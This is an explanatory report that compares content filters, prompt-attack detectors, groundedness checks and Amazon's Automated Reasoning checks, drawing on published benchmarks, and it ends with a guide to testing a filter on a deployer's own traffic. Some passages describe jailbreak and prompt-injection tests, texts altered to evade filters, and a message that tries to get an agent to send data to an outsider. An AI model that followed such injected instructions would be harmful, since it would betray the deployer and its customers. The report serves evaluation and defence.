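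| Harmful manipulation, including scams | 26% | 74% |
| Integrity, including plagiarism and spam | 21% | 66% |
| Privacy | 13% | 76% |
| Cyberattacks | 7% | 86% |

Azure's content filter is designed to detect four categories of content (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). Its detection rate averages 87% on the four table rows that match those categories and 34% on the other seven, which Microsoft does not list. On hate speech, it had the second-highest rate of all 24 systems.

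This table is more useful to a deployer than the 52.9% figure. A discussion forum for teenagers mainly needs the categories in which Azure is strong, but a coding assistant needs protection against requests for help with cyberattacks, and Azure missed 93 of 100 of those. Microsoft also lets customers define their own categories, which might fill some of the gaps, but Waibl and colleagues tested only the built-in function.

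The best specialised filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which anyone can download, detected 94.9% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5% with 0.3% false positives, and the difference in detection was not statistically significant. So specialised filters matched general models on this task, contrary to what the earlier BELLS results would suggest.

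Waibl and colleagues calculate that a filter with no false positives among 300 harmless requests could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 1.3%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 13 of the shop's 980 harmless messages a day.

The gap between the best and worst specialised filters was far larger than the gap between the two types, so knowing that a filter is specialised gives a buyer little idea of how well it works. ShieldGemma detected 18.3% of the harmful requests. OpenAI's free moderation service detected 74.1% and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless requests. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, detected 89.6% but wrongly flagged 20.3% of the harmless requests.

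Settings mattered here too. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" as well as safe or unsafe. If the researchers had not counted "controversial" as harmful, its detection rate would have dropped from 94.9% to 82.3%. General models' results depended on how their instruction was worded. In a separate trial, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 74.5% of the requests correctly with the short instruction and 84.5% with a longer one, while GPT-5.2 did better with the short one. Waibl and colleagues used the short instruction for every model, so the ranking understates how well Claude can do.

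Specialised filters had a clearer advantage in speed. At content moderation, the median specialised filter was about five times as fast as the median general model. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request and gpt-oss-120b took 0.72. The researchers did not time Azure. Cost depended more on how they ran a filter than on its type. Checking 1,000 requests one at a time with Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents, twice as much as with gpt-oss-120b, but processing them in large batches cut that to less than half a cent.

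Waibl and colleagues also compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. For 17 of the 22 systems with an earlier score, the detection rate for harmful requests changed by no more than two percentage points. Most of the larger changes came from the researchers' own scoring and settings, but Lakera Guard's false positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because the company had updated the product. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4.3 points for reasons the researchers could not identify, although they had requested the same version of the model.

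### BELLS-O: jailbreaks and prompt injections

The results changed when the requests were written as attacks. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems on 19,049 jailbreak prompts, including 1,945 with a harmless underlying request. They also ran a prompt-injection test with 2,228 prompts. Prompt injection is an attempt to replace the instructions that a deployer has given a model. Neither test included any safety service from the three cloud providers. The specialised group consisted of five detectors built for such attacks.

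| System | Type | Jailbreaks: detected (false positives) | Prompt injections: detected (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% (81.9%) | 95.6% (14.4%) |
| PIGuard | Specialised | 72.7% (58.5%) | 92.1% (0.3%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88.2% (14.7%) | 69.2% (2.6%) |

On jailbreaks, the specialised detectors raised many more false alarms than general models, with a median false positive rate of 50.4% against 14.2%. Waibl and colleagues attribute this to the specialised detectors' tendency to react to the form of an attack, whether or not the request inside is harmful.

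How much Lakera's 81.9% false-alarm rate matters depends on what the deployer wants to catch. The researchers labelled a harmless request as harmless even when it was wrapped in a jailbreak. A bank might want to know about anyone who tries to manipulate its chatbot, whatever they ask for, and by that standard many of Lakera's false alarms would be correct detections. The 81.9% rate is also a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because few customers phrase a harmless question as an attack. On plain harmless requests, Lakera's rate was 20.3%, which is much lower but would still annoy a lot of customers.

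The choice of question had the opposite effect on the prompt injection results. The general models had to judge whether a text was harmful, but many injections ask for nothing harmful, so correctly calling such a text harmless counted as a miss. This may explain why GPT-5.2 detected 96.0% of the injections in one dataset and 36.5% in the other, where many of the requests were fairly innocent. Asking the general models specifically about prompt injection might have narrowed the gap between them and the two leading detectors.

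Newer or larger general models mostly made fewer false alarms without catching more jailbreaks. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts, down from 15.9% for GPT-5.2, but it caught only 86.4% of the jailbreaks, down from 90.5%. Deployers who use a general model as a filter can't assume that upgrading it will make the filter stricter.

The 19 systems had a median detection rate of 11.6% for one type of attack, and 17 of them caught less than half. The other two caught at least 90%, but they also flagged at least 88% of the harmless prompts written in the same form. An average over many types of attack can hide such a weakness, even though an attacker needs only one type that works.

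### Test data that favoured one model

In the first evaluation by Waibl and colleagues, a small general model from the French company Mistral led by a wide margin, detecting about 97% of the harmful requests. They doubted this result because they had generated part of the test data with an uncensored version of another Mistral model. They suspected that the generator had left statistical traces in its text that a related model could detect but a human reader would not notice.

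To test this, they had an unrelated model paraphrase the 380 machine-written harmful requests and reran the evaluation. The Mistral model's detection rate fell to about 94%. No other system's score changed much, so the paraphrasing probably hadn't just made the requests harder to detect in general.

The drop of three percentage points may understate the effect of the paraphrasing, because it is an average over all 1,100 harmful requests, most of which had not changed. It corresponds to roughly 33 requests. If all 33 were among the 380 that the researchers had paraphrased, the model's detection rate on those 380 fell by about nine points. The distortion could be correspondingly larger in a dataset written entirely by one model.

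Selecting which machine-written texts to keep can also bias a test. Waibl and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to select the best candidates before people checked them. In the final dataset, Haiku detected 77.4% of the machine-written requests but only 57.8% of the others, a gap of 19.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 12.2 points, while the median for all systems was 2.8. The selection may have favoured requests that Claude models detect more easily, although the researchers could not establish this. Azure's gap was 4.0 points, which is within the margin of error.

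Given this finding, readers of a vendor's figures also need to know which model wrote the test texts and whether the winning filter is related to it. This matters more as testers generate more of their data with language models, as in the next two studies.

### Finance, law and other professional fields

General benchmarks contain few questions about insider trading or forged court documents. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on violations of professional and official rules. It is the only one of the four studies that includes Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Two authors list an affiliation with Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the work, but the comparison includes no Virtue AI product.

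The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents, such as laws, company codes of conduct and guidance from financial regulators, and used a language model to extract over 1,000 specific rules. Other models with weak safety training then wrote texts that broke each rule. To create harmless counterparts, a model changed each text as little as possible while making its purpose legitimate. The dataset has over 100,000 items, half of them harmful. The harmful and harmless texts often share a subject and much of their wording.

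The table shows the share of harmful items that each service detected. A range covers two or three subdivisions of a field.

| Field | Azure AI Content Safety | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Highest of the 19 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 10.7–13.2% | 27.9–49.9% | 85.1–88.3% |
| EU AI and data protection law | 0.3–1.3% | 27.1–35.6% | 79.3–90.2% |
| Human resources | 0.4–2.6% | 39.6–43.3% | 87.3–89.1% |
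| Finance | 0.0% | 53.0% | 86.0% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33.1% | 86.6% |
| Education | 1.8% | 43.9% | 84.4% |
| Code generation | 0.1% | 37.4% | 56.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.8% | 79.7% | 90.2% |

Amazon's service detected far more of the harmful items than Azure's in every field, but only two fields had any subdivision in which it caught more than half. The highest scores, shown in the right-hand column, come from several different filters, so no single product achieved all of them.

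These detection rates should be read alongside false positive rates, but the study's main comparison instead uses F1, which combines precision and detection rate. On data that is half harmful, flagging everything would give an F1 of 67%, and Amazon's filter exceeded that only in cybersecurity, at 80.2%. F1 on such data heavily penalises filters that are cautious about flagging, as most of the 19 were. In the social media field, the filters detected an average of 48% of harmful texts, and their average precision was 70%, meaning that about three in ten flags were wrong.

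Azure's near-zero results in finance and law fit the pattern from BELLS-O. A request for help with insider trading usually contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so Azure's content filter has no category for it. The social media results are harder to explain, because platforms' rules do cover hate speech and harassment. Kang and colleagues asked for both blatant and veiled violations, while the hate speech in BELLS-O was unambiguous. That difference, together with the threshold, may account for much of the gap between 90% in BELLS-O and 11–13% in the social media results.

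Kang and colleagues also tested whether five of the best filters could catch harmful texts that had been altered to evade them. All five had caught the original versions. After the alterations, WildGuard, a free filter from the Allen Institute for AI, missed 19.8% on average, and the larger of two Granite Guardian filters from IBM missed 92.8%. The two had performed about equally well on unaltered text in several fields. The researchers did not test Azure or Amazon this way, so a deployer who expects determined attackers has no comparable figure for either service.

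*EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a second study of specialist language, includes Azure but not Amazon or Google's cloud service. Researchers at the Korean university KAIST and KakaoBank, an online bank, built a filter called ExpGuard for finance, medicine and law, and compared it with existing filters. They give ExpGuard away, but they still had an interest in showing that it worked. Their test contains 2,275 items built around technical terms.

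Azure's F1 was 14.1% for prompts and 2.6% for responses, while ExpGuard scored 93.3% and 92.7%. Choi and colleagues report only F1, but it is possible to estimate what Azure detected. With precision *P* and F1 score *F*,

detection rate = *FP* / (2*P* − *F*).

Azure detected 7.6% of the harmful prompts if every prompt it flagged was harmful, and 8.2% if only half were. OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API did worse, with F1 scores below 1%.

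Much of ExpGuard's lead comes from its training data. The researchers created the training and test items with the same procedure, starting from the same kind of technical terms. When they retrained the filter without the specialist items, its F1 on prompts dropped from 93.3% to 85.3%, barely above the 84.4% of WildGuard, which was not trained on such data. This result shows that examples from a field help a filter recognise harm in that field, but another bank's traffic might not resemble KakaoBank's test items.

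Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt labeled harmful asks how to profit from differences in betting odds between bookmakers. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't always illegal, though many bookmakers forbid it. Staff with banking experience checked the financial items and mostly agreed with the labels that three language models had assigned, but no doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal items.

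Azure did much better on some older public datasets. Its F1 on a collection of prompts from OpenAI was 80.6%, the highest of the 12 filters compared, including ExpGuard. That collection uses categories close to Azure's own. In the same study, Azure's F1 was 5.3%, nearly the lowest, on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests covering a wider range of subjects.

### Where the tests agree

Three research teams, using different data, found that Azure's built-in filter misses most harmful requests outside its four categories. This finding is better supported than any exact detection rate because it does not depend on one team's texts or labels. Deployers can act on it before any testing by listing the harms that matter in their application and checking whether the service has a category for each.

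The tests also show that a filter that handles blatant cases well can fail on subtle ones. Amazon's older service failed on implicit hate speech, and Azure's results on veiled violations of social media rules suggest a similar weakness. False positives follow a similar pattern. Azure wrongly flagged 1.7% of plainly harmless requests in BELLS-O. Its predecessor wrongly flagged between 16% and 61% of harmless texts in the datasets of Hartmann and colleagues, many of which mentioned minority groups or used rough language. The products differ, but so do the harmless texts, and a low false-positive rate on easy examples is weak evidence of a low rate on difficult ones.

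In all three studies of current products, at least one free, downloadable filter had better overall results than the cloud services. The advantage shrinks when the comparison covers only what the cloud service is designed to detect. On the four BELLS-O categories that match Azure's own, Qwen3Guard detected 94% and Azure 87%. A deployer would have to weigh that difference against the work of running and updating its own filter.

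## Tests of groundedness and reasoning checks

Groundedness checks, which all three providers sell, can catch a wrong refund date that content filters let through. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks test answers against logical rules. Both are meant to catch hallucinations, which are statements that a language model has made up.

Companies that sell AI products ran all four of the tests below. In three of them, the company's own product was among those tested.

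### How a groundedness check works

According to Google Cloud, its check works in these steps:

1. The application sends the answer together with the source text, which the deployer can divide into as many as 200 passages.
2. The service splits the answer into claims. In the current version, each sentence counts as one claim.
3. It sets aside sentences that state no fact, such as "Here is what I found."
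4. It compares each remaining claim with the passages. A claim counts as grounded only if the passages support all of it.
5. It gives the whole answer a support score from 0 to 1, which roughly matches the share of claims that the passages support. On request, it also scores each claim.
6. It cites the passages whose support for a claim is strong enough to pass the citation threshold. The application then decides whether to show the answer.

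One of Google's examples checks a two-sentence answer against source texts about the film *Titanic*. The first sentence names James Cameron as the director, and the check cites a supporting passage. The second names Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet as the stars. Winslet was in the film but Pitt was not, so the whole sentence counts as ungrounded, and the answer's support score is 0.54.

This kind of average can hide an error in a long answer. If the shop's chatbot writes ten sentences and only the refund date is wrong, the support score should be around 0.9. A shop that withholds answers scoring below 0.6 would still send this one. To catch the mistake, it would have to check the score for each sentence.

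The citation threshold also works in the opposite direction from a content filter's threshold. Raising it requires stronger support for each claim, so more claims end up with no supporting citation.

### Grounded answers can be false

A groundedness check only compares an answer with the source text, so it can't tell whether the source is right. In an example from Microsoft's *Groundedness detection filter*, a user asks a support chatbot for the current interest rate, and the chatbot answers 5%. The source text reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." Microsoft's check flags the answer, and an optional correction feature, still in preview, changes it to "The interest rate is 4.5%."

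Suppose the rate has since risen to 5% and nobody has updated the source. The chatbot's original answer was then true but ungrounded, perhaps because the model had picked up the newer rate in training. The check has worked as designed, but the corrected answer gives the customer the wrong rate because it matches the outdated source. The correction also drops the date, which might have warned the customer that the figure was old.

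Benchmark testers would count that flag as a correct detection because they label answers by comparing them with the source, but a deployer counting incidents would consider it a false alarm. How often this happens depends on how well the deployer maintains its documents, which a test of the check alone can't measure.

Flagging a true but ungrounded answer can still be reasonable, because the deployer has no easy way to tell a model's knowledge from a lucky guess. A bank, for example, may prefer to withhold answers its staff can't trace to a document.

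### What the three services return

The three services differ in how precisely they locate a problem. The table draws on the providers' documentation and on Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison*, a test by a company that sells a competing check.

| | Azure | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Stretches of text within the answer | Each sentence | The answer as a whole |
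| What it returns | A grounded or ungrounded verdict; in "reasoning" mode, also an explanation for each ungrounded stretch | A support score for the answer, citations and, on request, a score for each sentence | A score and a verdict to block or not |
| What the deployer sets | Subject (medical or generic) and task (summary or question and answer) | Citation threshold | Separate thresholds for grounding and relevance |

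If the shop gets one verdict for the whole answer, it knows to withhold the answer but not which sentence to fix. A single verdict is enough for an application that replaces bad answers with a preset message. An application that rewrites them, or shows staff what to check, needs the location of the error. Microsoft recommends its faster mode, which gives no explanations, for applications where delay matters, so developers may see much more detail during testing than once the chatbot is running.

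Amazon's second threshold covers answers that the source supports but that don't address the customer's question, such as a correct sentence about delivery costs in reply to a question about refunds. According to AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations & safeguard apps* (2024), deployers can filter out answers that score low on either measure. Buyers should also check which version they have, because the older Classic tier doesn't support conversational uses, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*.

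### A test on drug information

Blue Guardrails tested seven tools, including those of all three cloud providers, on its own dataset, PlaceboBench. It built the dataset from 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centres. The company paired the questions with documents from the European Medicines Agency and had seven language models answer each question, which produced 483 answers. People then marked every stretch of text that the documents didn't support.

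The company's own tool correctly sorted 94.4% of the answers into those with and without unsupported text. Amazon's check came second with 62.3%, just ahead of RAGAS, an open-source tool that used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as its judge, with 62.0%. Vectara's tool came last of the seven tools with 53.6%.

Blue Guardrails points out that a tool that flagged every answer would score about 45%, so about 45% of the answers contain an error. A tool that flagged nothing would therefore score about 55%, which is higher than Vectara's 53.6%. Amazon's check scores about seven percentage points higher than flagging nothing would, a difference of roughly 35 of the 483 answers.

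How the company set thresholds explains a little of this. For Amazon, Vectara and RAGAS, it tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F1, which combines precision and detection rate. It then reported accuracy, which can be highest at a different threshold. On this data, flagging everything gives an F1 of about 62% and flagging nothing gives zero, so choosing the highest F1 tends to select thresholds that flag many answers, even if they misclassify more answers overall. Vectara's tool would have been about a percentage point more accurate with a threshold so strict that it flagged nothing.

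This can't explain the gap between the six tools and the winner, at least for the three whose thresholds the company tuned. If any of those three could have reached 94% accuracy at some threshold, its F1 score there would also have been above 90%, and the company's search would have found that threshold.

Azure's result needs more caution because Blue Guardrails scored its check on only 294 of the 483 answers. The check can't handle source text longer than 55,000 characters. The 294 answers may have been easier or harder than the rest, and the share with errors may have differed, so the 45% and 55% baselines don't necessarily apply. The limit may matter more to a deployer than the score. Checking the other 189 answers would have required shortening or splitting the source text, and splitting it could separate a claim from the passage that supports it.

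Four of the tools also mark where the unsupported text is. On this task, Azure, Google and MiniCheck, an open-source tool, had F1 scores of 22% to 24%, while Blue Guardrails' own tool had 92.3%. An F1 score of 24% or lower means that a tool missed at least three quarters of the unsupported text, or was wrong about at least three quarters of what it flagged. Some of these errors could arise because Google's check and MiniCheck judge whole sentences, while the human annotators marked exact stretches of text. A strict comparison would penalise a tool for flagging a full sentence that contained one wrong number.

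It is hard to know how far the 94.4% would carry over to other data. Blue Guardrails, which built the winning tool, also built the dataset and decided what counted as unsupported. RAGAS did poorly even with a strong model as its judge, which could mean that the task is hard, or that the annotators followed rules that only Blue Guardrails' tool was designed to apply. The documents were also long and technical, so all seven tools might do much better on simpler text, such as a shop's two-page refund policy.

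### Shelf and Guardrails AI

*Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations* describes a simpler test of Azure's check alone, run by Shelf, which sells software for managing the documents that AI answers draw on. Shelf took 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from a public dataset, each with a passage containing the answer, and shuffled the answers among 250 of the pairs.

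Azure flagged 121 of the 1,000 pairs, 88 with a shuffled answer and 33 with the original one. Its detection rate was 35%, its false positive rate 4% and its precision 73%. If a shop's chatbot gave 50 unsupported answers in every 1,000, a check with the same rates would catch about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 42 supported answers, so its precision would be only 30%.

Most shuffled answers have nothing to do with the question, so they should be easier to catch than a plausible wrong date, and missing two thirds of them looks bad. But answers in this dataset are mostly short phrases, and a bare name or number gives a check much less information than a chatbot's full sentence. Shelf gives no date for the test but cites a 2024 paper, so Microsoft may have improved the service since.

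Shelf also compares Azure's F1 of 47.4% with 63.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 78.7% for a small model that researchers trained for the task. Those two scores come from a different dataset, *RAGTruth* (Niu et al., 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 answers written by language models in which people marked the errors by hand. Shelf did not run Azure's check on those answers, so the comparison can't establish that GPT-4 would do better.

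Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks the company's own tool first with 0.77, ahead of MiniCheck (0.75), Microsoft (0.65), Vectara (0.63) and Google (0.50). The results table labels these scores only "Metric", but Guardrails AI writes in the conclusion that Google's and Microsoft's tools "lag in accuracy", which suggests that the scores are accuracy. If they are, and if half of the test items contained errors, Google's tool did no better than random guessing.

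MiniCheck came a close second in this test, but in Blue Guardrails' test it was among the six tools that scored 62.3% or less. A deployer can't assume the cloud services' results would transfer to other data any better.

### How Automated Reasoning checks work

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks are meant for rules with many conditions, such as who qualifies for a mortgage or a refund. An, Bayless and colleagues explain the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Nearly all of them work at AWS.

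The deployer uploads a document, and a language model turns it into variables and rules. For a park's price list, one variable might record whether the visit falls in the low season, and one rule might set the low-season fee at 75% of the regular fee. The deployer can inspect, test and correct these rules before using them.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into logic. Each translation has a conclusion and premises, which are the facts the customer or chatbot takes as given. By default, the service continues only if all three translations mean the same thing.

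A solver then tests the conclusion. A solver is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If *M* stands for the rules, *P* for the premises and *C* for the conclusion, the three main results are:

- **Valid:** *M* and *P* together imply *C*.
- **Invalid:** *M* and *P* together imply that *C* is false.
- **Satisfiable:** *M* and *P* imply neither, so *C* could be true or false.

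The service returns "Impossible" if the premises contradict the rules. It returns one of three other results if the text is too ambiguous, too complex or too loosely related to the policy to translate.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a visitor over 65 who has $35.40 and wants to visit a park in the low season. The chatbot answers that this is not enough. The low-season fee is $37.50. A 40% senior discount lowers it to $22.50, a processing fee raises it to $32.50, and 10% tax brings it to $35.75, so the visitor appears to be 35 cents short.

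But the park also sells credit at 60 cents per dollar. Using credit reduces the discount to 25%, so the fee before tax rises to about $38.13. The visitor can pay $15 of that with credit bought for $9. The total with tax is then about $35.34, which she can afford. The solver found this option and returned "Satisfiable", with one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which she doesn't. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer. Opus 4.1 assumed that a smaller discount had to make the visit more expensive.

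A groundedness check might also miss this error, because no single sentence in the price list contradicts the answer. The mistake only appears when someone combines the rules. A solver adds much less when the answer is a single fact, such as a refund date.

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks only return findings, and the application determines whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

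### What "up to 99% accuracy" measures

AWS has advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" for these checks since their general release in August 2025. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) does not explain how the company measured this. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes the figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the claim in nearly the same words. In Amazon's own published test, the service recognised 15 of every 100 correct answers, though a buyer could easily take the claim to mean that it recognises 99.

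For that test, An and colleagues started with a public dataset of questions about policy documents. They used 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing the claim. They ran every example three times, which gave 1,689 decisions. The service approved correct answers in 169 of 1,131 runs, and answers it should not have approved in 10 of 558.

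| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Precision of approvals | 169/179 | 94.4% |
| Accuracy | (169 + 548)/1,689 | 42% |
| Correct answers approved | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |

The advertised 99% is probably soundness, which An and colleagues define as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The paper's first version (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), published three months after the launch, also reported soundness above 99%, and none of the other measures in the table comes close. However, AWS doesn't confirm that the two figures are linked, and it may have used a different test.

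Soundness is a weak measure by itself. A check that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 99% if only 1% of the chatbot's answers were wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness "rewards abstention" and also report the share of correct answers approved. They chose soundness because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to get a wrong approval. Soundness is reasonable to measure, but "accuracy" is the wrong word for it. On this data, the service was 42% accurate, while approving everything would have been 67% accurate.

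A customer who sees an approved answer would care more about precision, the share of approved answers that are correct. Ten of the 179 approvals were wrong, about one in 18. That is a high error rate for a product AWS advertises as offering "provable assurance".

The paper's comparison with other methods gives a better idea of what the logic adds.

| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Precision of approvals |
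|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 92.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 118 | 976 | 89.2% |

Amazon's service made by far the fewest wrong approvals of these four, mostly because it approved so little. Its approvals were only slightly more likely to be right than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which approved almost four times as many correct answers. With only ten wrong approvals, and three runs of each example, the difference in precision could easily be due to chance. The comparison leaves out the groundedness checks that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell, so a deployer can't use it to choose between those and Automated Reasoning checks.

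Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers about a policy in a day, and 900 are correct. At the rates in Amazon's test, the service would approve about 134 correct answers and two wrong ones. It would leave the other 864 unconfirmed, including 766 correct ones. If a bank sent unconfirmed answers to its staff, they would still have to read most of the chatbot's output.

An and colleagues argue that unconfirmed answers are not failures, because a language model can use the solver's feedback to revise them. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The service itself decided which revised answers to approve, so the 46% doesn't show how many were right. A more reassuring result comes from 14 questions that the source documents couldn't answer. After models revised their answers to these questions, Amazon's service approved one, while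 the four other methods approved between 9 and 14.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and every round of revision adds another check. Google Cloud says its groundedness check takes less than half a second. Few customers in a live chat would wait for three rounds of revision, but someone assessing a mortgage application might.

### What the proof does not cover

The solver's proof guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the rules and premises it receives. Language models write all of these and make mistakes, so a system built on proof can still approve a wrong answer. *Draft-and-Prune*, by Ni, Liang and colleagues, describes the same problem in other systems of this kind, where a translation may run without errors and still "encode incorrect semantics".

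The first translation turns the document into rules. An and colleagues found that it often missed exceptions that appeared elsewhere in the document. For example, Ryanair's refund policy states near the beginning that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The language model turned both statements into strict rules, so the service returned "Impossible" for a correct answer about a passenger who had been denied boarding.

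Sometimes the document itself is unclear. Ryanair's policy offers a possible refund after a delay of at least five hours but doesn't specify whether that includes people who took the flight anyway. Someone at the airline has to decide, because the answer can't be deduced from the policy.

Human review of the rules helped a good deal in a small test on the Ryanair policy. The service approved 11 of 44 correct answers before the review and 20 afterwards. Of the 18 answers it should not have approved, it approved two before the review and none afterwards. The review took several hours, and the reviewers had already used some of the test questions while correcting the rules. Even if the true rate of wrong approvals were 15%, a test with only 18 such answers would find none about one time in twenty.

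Since February 2026, deployers have been able to compare each rule in an AWS Automated Reasoning policy with the passage it came from, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026). This makes it easier for a reviewer to notice a misread sentence, but it helps less with an exception that the rule leaves out, because the reviewer has to know to look elsewhere in the document.

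The second translation turns the customer's question and the chatbot's answer into logic. Using three language models cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 in Amazon's test. But all three models can misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and the service would then assign full confidence to the wrong translation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose a different safeguard in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. Their method translates a statement into logic, back into ordinary language and into logic again, then tests whether the two logical versions match. A mismatch reveals an error, but a match is only evidence that the translation was right.

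A "Valid" result also covers only what the rules have variables for. In an AWS example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the school's rules accept late homework with a doctor's note but have no variable for whether the note is genuine, the service may call the statement valid.

The proof also doesn't show that the source document is correct. If the shop changes its refund period from three days to fourteen and nobody uploads the new policy, the solver can still produce a valid proof from the old policy that a customer's money will arrive within three days.

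## How to test a service on your own traffic

Published tests measure a service on texts that someone else chose. A deployer can find out how it performs on the deployer's own traffic in six steps:

1. Write a policy that defines what the service should stop.
2. Take a sample of real conversations.
3. Have two people label the sample, and measure how well they agree.
4. Run the service on live traffic without letting it block anything.
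5. Choose a threshold by comparing the cost of a miss with the cost of a wrong block.
6. Repeat the test after every change.

Suppose a large retailer runs this test for its support chatbot, which has a million conversations a month. Of these, 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. The retailer doesn't know that number, and most of the difficulty of the test comes from estimating it.

### Writing the policy

The retailer's policy might cover threats against staff, requests for another customer's data and attempts to trick the chatbot into issuing refunds. It also needs rulings on borderline cases, such as a customer who mentions a violent partner while changing her address. The retailer should decide these cases before the test, because the decisions can affect the results as much as the filter does.

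*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), for example, tests a filter that Uber built for its customer-facing AI agents. Uber runs the filter on its own servers using Qwen3, a downloadable language model, so it is not a cloud service. Some of the test messages combined a legitimate request with a forbidden one, such as a valid booking followed by an instruction to send data to an outsider. The filter blocked 92% of these mixed messages. It made the same decisions under both policies tested, but its false positive rate was 3.6% under the policy that forbids mixed messages and 17.1% under the one that allows them.

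### Sampling and labelling

A random sample of 3,000 conversations would contain about three harmful ones. The sample is large enough to measure the false positive rate. If the service flags 30 of the harmless conversations, the rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.4%. But three harmful conversations are too few for a useful estimate of the detection rate, so the retailer has to collect more from past complaints, flagged conversations and examples that its staff write. It should keep these apart from the random sample, because mixing them in would raise the prevalence of harmful conversations and make the service's precision look much better than it is.

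The sample should include weekends, sales periods and every language that customers use. One persistent attacker can fill a sample with near-copies of one message, so Pal and colleagues limit how many examples can come from any one source. They also redact the conversations they keep, restrict access to them and delete them after a set period, which matters for a retailer whose customers type in addresses and card numbers.

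Two reviewers then label the conversations separately, without seeing whether the service flagged them. To measure agreement, the retailer needs a batch with plenty of difficult cases, because reviewers will nearly always agree on ordinary questions about deliveries. Suppose they label 500 conversations and get these results:

| | Second reviewer: harmful | Second reviewer: harmless |
|---|---|---|
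| First reviewer: harmful | 40 | 15 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 15 | 430 |

They agree on 470 of the 500, or 94%, but most of that agreement is about harmless conversations. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Each reviewer called 11% of the conversations harmful, so *e* is 0.11² + 0.89², or about 0.80, and kappa is about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reviewers disagreed on 30 of the 70 conversations that at least one of them called harmful. The retailer should go through those 30, clarify the policy and have the reviewers label a new batch.

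Small labelling errors have a large effect when harm is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations is harmful, and reviewers wrongly label one in 1,000 of the harmless ones as harmful. In a million conversations, they would add 999 false cases to the 1,000 real ones. A third person should therefore check every conversation in the random sample that either reviewer labels harmful, which takes little time because there are so few.

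Language models can do some of the labelling. At Uber, a model stronger than the one in the filter reads each conversation and the policy, without seeing the filter's decision. An independent check then settles the cases where the two disagree. It also covers a sample of the cases where they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

### Running the service without blocking

Next, the service scores live conversations while the chatbot answers as usual. Amazon calls this detect mode. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the service reports what it found, with a confidence level, and that it took no action. Google Cloud recommends starting with the equivalent mode in Model Armor, "Inspect only", and switching to blocking after studying the logs.

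This is harder with Microsoft's built-in filters. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of its Foundry portal, customers need approval to run the four harm filters without blocking. Only "managed" customers can apply, and Microsoft is not accepting new managed customers. Any customer can run Prompt Shields, the prompt-attack filter, without blocking.

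The retailer can get around the restriction in two ways. It can block only high-severity content, since Microsoft can still report the severity of text that the filter lets through. Or it can send copies of its traffic to the separate Azure AI Content Safety interface and use the returned severity levels to compare thresholds, as Microsoft suggests for customers who find errors.

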